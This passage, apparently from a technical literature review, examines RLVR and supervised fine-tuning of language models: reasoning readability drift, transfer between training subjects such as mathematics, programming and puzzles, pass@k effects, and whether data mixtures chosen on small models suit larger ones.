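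They prove that RLVR sets no limit on this distance, because a model can keep getting the right answers however strange its reasoning becomes. Supervised fine-tuning does set a limit, because the model must keep assigning reasonable probability to the example solutions. These results concern what is possible, so a particular supervised run could still drift further than a particular RLVR run, as Sullivan and Koller point out.

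They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that developers may have to accept less readable reasoning in exchange for better performance. The theorem doesn't establish that, because its definition counts making fewer mistakes than people as drift. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly as people do when they reach a given answer but reaches the right one 99.9% of the time. Its drift is 0.37. At 99.9999% accuracy, it is 1.06, and it grows without limit as accuracy approaches 100%, though every sentence remains ordinary.

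Keeping reasoning readable may still lower performance in practice. When DeepSeek rewarded DeepSeek-R1 for keeping to one language, the model's reasoning became more readable but its performance fell. The theorem gives no estimate of how large such a drop would be.

### Three small models on GSM8K

Sullivan and Koller trained three base models on GSM8K, with five seeds each for RLVR and supervised fine-tuning. To measure readability, they cut off each piece of reasoning at ten points and had three other small models guess the final answer from the truncated text, without seeing the question. The last column of the table summarises how much better or worse these readers did with reasoning from the RLVR models than with reasoning from the supervised models. A negative number means the RLVR reasoning was harder to follow.

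| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After supervised training | Readability difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

(The scores before training include correct answers after which the model carried on and invented new questions.)

The differences hardly changed when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy. Their explanation is that Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly needed to learn to stop after answering, while Llama and Gemma had to find new ways of reasoning, which also changed how they wrote. Gemma drifted less than Llama, which they attribute to its having too few correct answers to learn much. If so, a small model can keep its ordinary language because training barely changed the model.

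The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of three models can't separate the effect of the task's novelty from the other differences between Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The comparison with supervised training also exaggerates the evidence for drift, because the supervised models learned from human-written GSM8K solutions, a style the readers may well have seen in their own training. Without a readability score for the untrained models, it is unclear how much RLVR reduced readability and how much supervised training improved it. The published examples are mostly stilted and repetitive, with some confused wording, but a person can follow them.

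Sullivan and Koller say that limited resources kept them to models of 1B to 1.5B parameters. GSM8K was the only dataset they found that had written solutions and that all three models could learn by both methods. They acknowledge that the drift was much milder than in some frontier models, citing an example from OpenAI's GPT-5 that consists of disconnected fragments. They did not run experiments to test the theorem about capping drift.

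Dang and Ngo's 1.5B model produced unreadable text, but its accuracy fell at the same time, so its training was probably breaking down. Frontier models may differ, as Sullivan and Koller cite Jose's 2025 finding that removing the unreadable passages from these models' reasoning considerably lowered their performance, which suggests that the models were using them. Nobody has shown a 1.5B model whose reasoning becomes unreadable while its accuracy keeps rising.

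## Training on mathematics alone or on a mixture of subjects

Most small-model studies train only on mathematics. In studies that compared training corpora, training on mathematics improved performance in some other subjects and worsened it in others, and which of these happened often depended on the starting model. Training on a mixture of subjects usually gave better performance across subjects. However, no published study appears to have searched for the best reinforcement-learning mixture at about 1B parameters and then repeated the search on a much larger model.

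### Six subjects at 7B and 32B

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, simulation and tables. (In a simulation problem, the model must predict a program's output from its input, or an input from its output, without running the program.) In separate runs, they trained the 7B and 32B Qwen2.5 base models on 3,000 problems from each subject and on all 18,000 together. Each run continued until its validation score levelled off.

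Scores in mathematics, programming and science rose whatever the training subject, but those in logic, simulation and tables rose much less unless the training included the subject being tested. The pattern was very similar at 7B and 32B, which is some of the best evidence that transfer between subjects works similarly in larger models. The researchers suggest that pretraining had already covered the first three subjects well, so almost any training could bring those skills out. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the pretraining.

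Training on unrelated data raised scores much more on the easy tests, MATH-500 and HumanEval, than on AIME24 and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder programming problems. A gain on MATH-500 alone is therefore poor evidence that the model learned something from a particular training corpus.

Another familiar finding also depended on the subject. Reinforcement learning made answers longer in mathematics and science, but shorter in programming, logic and tables.

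The Guru team then trained both models on the whole collection and compared them with Open-Reasoner-Zero, which another team had trained from the same base models, mainly on mathematics. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | Guru 7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Guru 32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 77.3 | 80.8 | 86.0 | 89.8 |
| AIME24 | 17.5 | 16.3 | 34.9 | 47.5 |
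| HumanEval | 82.6 | 67.4 | 90.9 | 84.3 |
| HiTab (tables) | 74.2 | 54.1 | 82.0 | 63.3 |
| Zebra puzzles | 39.4 | 1.0 | 45.2 | 0.5 |
| Average of 17 tests | 43.3 | 35.4 | 54.2 | 47.5 |

The models trained on the mixture had higher averages than those trained on mathematics alone, by 7.9 points at 7B and 6.7 at 32B. On AIME24, however, the mixture-trained model was a point ahead at 7B and almost 13 points behind at 32B. The two projects differed in more than their choice of subjects, so that choice may not have caused these gaps.

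Pass@k results on AIME24 also differed by model size. The untrained 7B model matched Guru 7B at 64 attempts, but the untrained 32B model stayed below Guru 32B over the range tested. This difference could come from a few questions. On zebra puzzles, both Guru models stayed ahead of the untrained models.

### Combinations that helped and hurt

In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The table gives the base model's average scores in percent.

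| Training subjects | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 | 31.5 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 | 45.1 |
| Programming | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 | 35.8 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics and programming | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 | 48.9 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 | 48.4 |
| Programming and puzzles | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 | 50.9 |
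| All three | 49.8 | 73.6 | 49.7 | 56.6 |

(The 73.6 is calculated from the other averages in its row.)

The effects of single subjects did not predict the effects of combinations. Training on mathematics alone lowered the programming score by 3 points and training on puzzles alone raised it by 4, but training on both lowered it by 23. Adding programming problems to the mixture brought the score back up.

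Models trained on puzzles alone scored highest on puzzles, and Li, Pan and colleagues conclude that puzzles need specialised training. But they allowed 25 passes through the data for puzzles alone and only 12 for any mixture that included mathematics, so the mixed models may have scored lower because they had less training.

The averages also depend heavily on tests that resemble the training problems. Most of the gain in mathematics came from Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, which was also in the training data. On MATH-500, mathematics training raised the score from 56.4% to 72.0%, and puzzle training alone raised it to 67.6%, nearly three quarters of the same gain.

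The same training data could have opposite effects on different starting models. Training on programming data lowered the base model's MATH-500 score from 56.4% to 50.8% but raised the instruct model's from 69.0% to 72.0%. The researchers found that the base model had learned a rigid answer format from the programming data, which made its answers hard to extract on other tests.

Prompt format mattered even more in another experiment. After training on one set of puzzles, the instruct model scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the prompt format used in training and 1.8% with Qwen's usual one. The model had not lost its mathematical ability, so a drop in another subject is weak evidence of lost ability until someone has checked the format. Open-Reasoner-Zero's scores of about 1% on zebra puzzles are weak evidence for the same reason. Li, Pan and colleagues trained the same 7B base model on mathematics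 and measured 18% on their own set of zebra puzzles.

The ranking of reward designs changed between two sets of puzzles, although the model size was the same. When the model had to work out which characters were lying, a right-or-wrong reward gave the best final score. When it had to fill in a whole grid, it almost never did so without a mistake. Training with the right-or-wrong reward collapsed on these puzzles, while giving credit for each correct cell worked. A method's rank can therefore depend on the training problems, even within one subject.

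### Mathematics by imitation or by reward

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO for training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. The fine-tuning used correct worked solutions from Qwen3-32B, while GRPO used a reward for correct answers. Each row of the table shows averages over four tests, in percent.

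| Kind of test | Before training | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions and facts | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where the table has 51.0, but its four individual scores average 51.0.)

Both methods helped with mathematics and other reasoning, but only supervised training did serious damage elsewhere. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast in more than 20 published models of various sizes and families. They summarised each model with a transferability index:

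$$\text{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tests}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100$$

The relative gain is the change in a score divided by the starting score, which gives tests with low starting scores a lot of weight. On the third group of tests, the reinforcement-learning model's index is 29, and about 88% of that comes from CoQA, a test of conversational questions, where the score rose from 10% to 28%. The index can also rank models strangely, so the individual scores are a better guide. One supervised model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, kept a higher average on this group than the other supervised model (29.0% against 21.1%) but has a much worse index (−250 against −41), because it gained less in mathematics and the formula divides by that gain.

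To explain the contrast, the researchers measured how far training moved the model's internal activations. Reinforcement learning moved them less on mathematics and other reasoning, but on the third group, where the scores differed most, the shifts were nearly equal (36.9 and 38.2). The size of the shift therefore doesn't explain much of the contrast.

### The same problems on Qwen and Gemma

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, whose scaling curves are described earlier, took their 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B on these problems, and a second copy of Qwen on both these and the 5,000 programming problems. The table shows results from some of their 18 tests, in percent.

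| Test | Qwen before | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code | Gemma before | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 30.2 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 49.7 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 71.7 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
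| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 20.6 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

After mathematics training, one model's score rose and the other's fell on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics. The models come from different families, but the Gemma model had also been instruction-tuned beforehand and the Qwen model had not, so some of Qwen's gains may have come from learning to answer in the expected way. On ACPBench, for example, Gemma started well ahead, but the two finished within about a point of each other.

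The programming problems raised Qwen's CodeContests score by almost seven points compared with mathematics alone, but its ToolUse and IFEval scores fell slightly further than they had with mathematics alone. In one ToolUse example, the untrained model made the correct call and stopped. The mathematics-trained model made the same call but kept generating text, inventing further conversation and repeating it, so the grader marked it wrong.

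These results weaken the claim that reinforcement learning on mathematics protects other abilities. Huan and colleagues had reported slight gains for Qwen on IFEval and on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, but Cheng, Huang and colleagues found losses of about seven points on both. The two teams also report different ACPBench scores for the starting model, 10.7% in Huan and colleagues' study and 54.3% in the later one. With the higher baseline, the average gain on "other reasoning" in Huan and colleagues' table would shrink from about 21 points to 10.

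Supervised training again did more damage. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen on 10 of them. Forgetting alone can't explain some of these scores, since Qwen fell from 42% to 0% on one science test but rose from 42% to 56% on GPQA-Diamond. The zero is more likely due to an unsuitable answer format or unfinished answers.

### Pass@k with and without programming problems

Cheng, Huang and colleagues also gave each model 1,024 attempts per problem. These are Qwen's results in percent. BoxNet is a planning puzzle about moving boxes to their targets.

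| Test | Measure | Before training | Mathematics | Mathematics and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | pass@1 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 44.4 |
| AIME24 | pass@1024 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
| AIME25 | pass@1 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 31.2 |
| AIME25 | pass@1024 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| CodeContests | pass@1 | 19.7 | 25.8 | 31.6 |
| CodeContests | pass@1024 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 60.5 |
| BoxNet | pass@1 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
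| BoxNet | pass@1024 | 34.0 | 51.0 | 67.0 |

On CodeContests, training on mathematics alone slightly raised pass@1024, from 238 of 377 problems solved to 240. Adding programming problems to the training data gave the best pass@1 but lowered pass@1024 to 228 problems, slightly below the untrained model. Compared with the untrained model, the model trained on both subjects gained 12 problems and lost 22, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time.

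Some losses on individual problems were clearly real. One problem asks for the sum of differences between all pairs in a long list. The untrained model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its correct programs sorted the list first. All of the mixed model's programs ran out of time, so it never solved the problem.

The AIME changes are even weaker evidence. After mathematics training, two questions were newly solved and two were no longer solved, and most of these had only one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts when they were solved. BoxNet gives better evidence that training can widen coverage, because pass@1024 nearly doubled with the mixed data. Gemma's pass@1024 on BoxNet rose from 16% to 30% even though its pass@1 fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, because it solved more of the problems at least once but succeeded less often overall.

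### Training as a shift among strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain these results with a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Reinforcement learning makes strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and the change spreads to other problems in proportion to their similarity. With two strategies, A and B, and one training problem, their formula reduces to

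$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(A)}{P_{\text{after}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(A)}{P_{\text{before}}(B)} \times m^{c}$$

Here m is the factor by which training multiplied the odds of A against B on the training problem, and c measures how similar the new problem is to the training problem.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose A is algebra and B is checking every case. Only algebra works on the training problem, and training raises its probability there from 50% to 90%. The odds go from 1:1 to 9:1, so m is 9. The table applies this to three test problems with c = 1, assuming the model always succeeds when it picks the strategy that works.

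| Strategy that works | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, already common | 60% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Search, rare | 1% | 0.1% | 92% | 25% |
| Algebra, rare | 0.1% | 0.9% | 23% | 90% |

On a test of problems like the first two, pass@1 would rise and pass@256 would fall. On a test of problems like the first and third, both would rise. In neither case did the model learn a new strategy. Training on programming problems that reward searching would make B more likely again, so a change in the mixture could reverse the result.

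To look for such shifts, the researchers used a language model to sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by strategy. The average number of different strategies in 16 answers to a question fell from 3.24 before mathematics training to 2.66 afterward. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the untrained model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies weren't necessarily new, because a strategy with a 5% chance of appearing in each answer would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time.

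The account fits the results, but it would fit almost any result. Nobody measured the similarity c between real problems, so the formula can't yet predict which subjects a new mixture will help or harm. It also assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it can't describe a model learning new ones.

### More data, different data or harder data

When a study adds subjects to the training data, it may also change how much the model trains. In the small Guru experiments, each single-subject run used 3,000 problems, while the mixed run combined the problems from all six subjects, for a total of 18,000. The mixed run matched or beat the single-subject runs on most tests, but this could have come from the number of problems rather than their variety. Comparing training on 18,000 mathematics problems with training on 18,000 mixed problems would separate the two effects.

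Cheng, Huang and colleagues kept the number of steps fixed, so the programming problems they added partly replaced mathematics. Training drew 102,400 problems, in 200 steps of 512. Programming made up about 9% of the enlarged collection, so uniform sampling would make roughly 9,700 of those draws programming problems. Qwen therefore trained on less mathematics, yet its AIME24 score was 13 points higher than with mathematics alone. Each mixture had only one run, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

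Replacing one subject's training data with data from other subjects does more harm when the subjects don't help each other. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, trained 4B and 8B Qwen3 models on five subjects, with instruction following as 19% of the mixture. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the mixed 4B model gained 9.5 points, while a 4B model trained only on instruction following gained 18.7. At 8B, the mixed model gained about 70% as much as the single-subject model. Mathematics scores, however, were higher with the mixture than with mathematics alone at both sizes.

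Changing the difficulty of the problems can also affect other subjects. The Guru team trained the 7B model for 200 steps on mathematics problems of all difficulties or on a harder selection. The harder set raised the AMC score from 52% to 58% and AIME24 from 16% to 22%, but it lowered HumanEval from 82% to 73%. A team that tested only mathematics would have chosen the harder set without noticing the cost. (In the 4B experiments described earlier, a mixture of difficulties worked better than easy problems alone.)

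The order of the training problems can also matter. When Li, Pan and colleagues trained the base model on the liar puzzles in order of difficulty, it reached 97.3%, compared with 94.3% for a random order. Comparisons of subjects should therefore match both the difficulty and the order of the problems, but few of them currently match both.

### Does the best mixture change with model size?

The best mixture of subjects probably depends on the model's size, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. Most of the training a 1B model spends on hard programming problems could be wasted for this reason, even if the same problems are among the most useful for a 32B model.

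The closest thing to a direct test comes from *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an account of building a company's internal assistant. To save money, the team used an 8B model to search for the best mixture of tool-use data for a 32B model. As the share of ordinary text replies rose from 20% to 70%, accuracy on multi-step tool use fell from 23% to 12%, so the team chose 20%. Within that share, 10% of the examples were requests that no available tool could meet, included to teach the model when not to call one.

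The team rechecked the direction of these two effects at 32B. Adding the impossible requests raised the 32B model's score at recognising them from 78.3% to 88.5%. The team had expected these settings to transfer because they correct a habit rather than teach a skill. It made no such claim about the split between English and Russian data, which it chose at 8B and did not recheck at 32B. The team ran each setting once, on one narrow task, and the larger model was four times the size of the smaller. The result supports using a smaller model to test the direction of an effect, but not copying exact percentages from it.

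Wu and colleagues used one fixed mixture at 4B and 8B, so they did not test which mixture was best. They compared mixed training with two ways of combining five single-subject models. One adds up the changes in their weights, and the other trains a new model to imitate them. Mixed training came last at 4B, with an average of 62.3% against 63.7% and 63.3%, and first at 8B, with 54.6% against 53.7% and 53.2%. The gaps are small, and the 4B model is a later version with better post-training that outperforms the 8B one, so size does not clearly explain the change in ranking. In both models, mathematics, science and programming helped one another, while instruction following and tool use were nearly independent of the rest.

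Adjusting the mixture of subjects during training would avoid the need to transfer a mixture from one model to another. In *Transferability for General Reasoning*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) choose a subject for each step based on how much the model is currently learning from it and how closely its gradient (the direction of its update) matches those of the other subjects. If two gradients point the same way, a small step that helps one subject should also help the other. On six subjects, this method beat random sampling, a hand-made schedule and a method based only on current learning, for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. It beat the method based only on current learning by at most 2.8 points.

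In these experiments, training on mathematics was among the least effective ways to improve scores in other subjects. Training on tables raised simulation scores by 14.6 points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. This is a concern because the literature relies so much on mathematics, though a larger model might show a different pattern.

Researchers have tested whether data mixtures chosen on small models also suit larger ones more often in pretraining than in reinforcement learning, with conflicting results. *Domain2Vec* (2025) reports that the ranking of mixtures of two text collections hardly changed between models of 83 million and 1.6 billion parameters, as long as the validation text stayed the same. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that mixtures chosen on small models may not scale well, and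 argues for taking model size into account when calculating the mixture.

Two other studies reused a smaller model's mixture on a larger one. In *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026), the proposed method's mixtures ranked better on average than the alternatives on both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. In *MergeMix* (2026), a mixture chosen on an 8B model beat a hand-tuned one on a 16B model. These results show that a small model's mixture can be good enough to use on a larger model, though a separate search on the larger model might have found a better one. Both studies also concern learning to predict text, where even a weak model gets a training signal from every token.

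A mixture chosen in a short pilot can be wrong for a much longer run, even with the same model. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters on a small high-quality text collection and a much larger web collection. A longer run repeats the small collection more often, so the best share of the mixture to give it falls. For the 1.17B model, a pilot with a sixteenth of the final tokens gave a web share that was wrong by 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers also cut both collections to a sixteenth of their size, so that the pilot repeated text as often as the final run would, the error fell to 0.10.

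The correction helped most when there was only one short pilot. For the 1.17B model, extrapolating the trend from two pilots of different lengths without the correction was about as accurate. For the 30M model, a single pilot gave a worse estimate with the correction than without it.

Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty whenever one subject has few problems. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' mixed run, each problem came up about twice in 200 steps, but a 20-step pilot would have reached only a fifth of them. If the pilot also drew on only a tenth of the collection, it would repeat its problems as often as the full run, but nobody has yet tested whether such a pilot predicts the best mixture for reinforcement learning.
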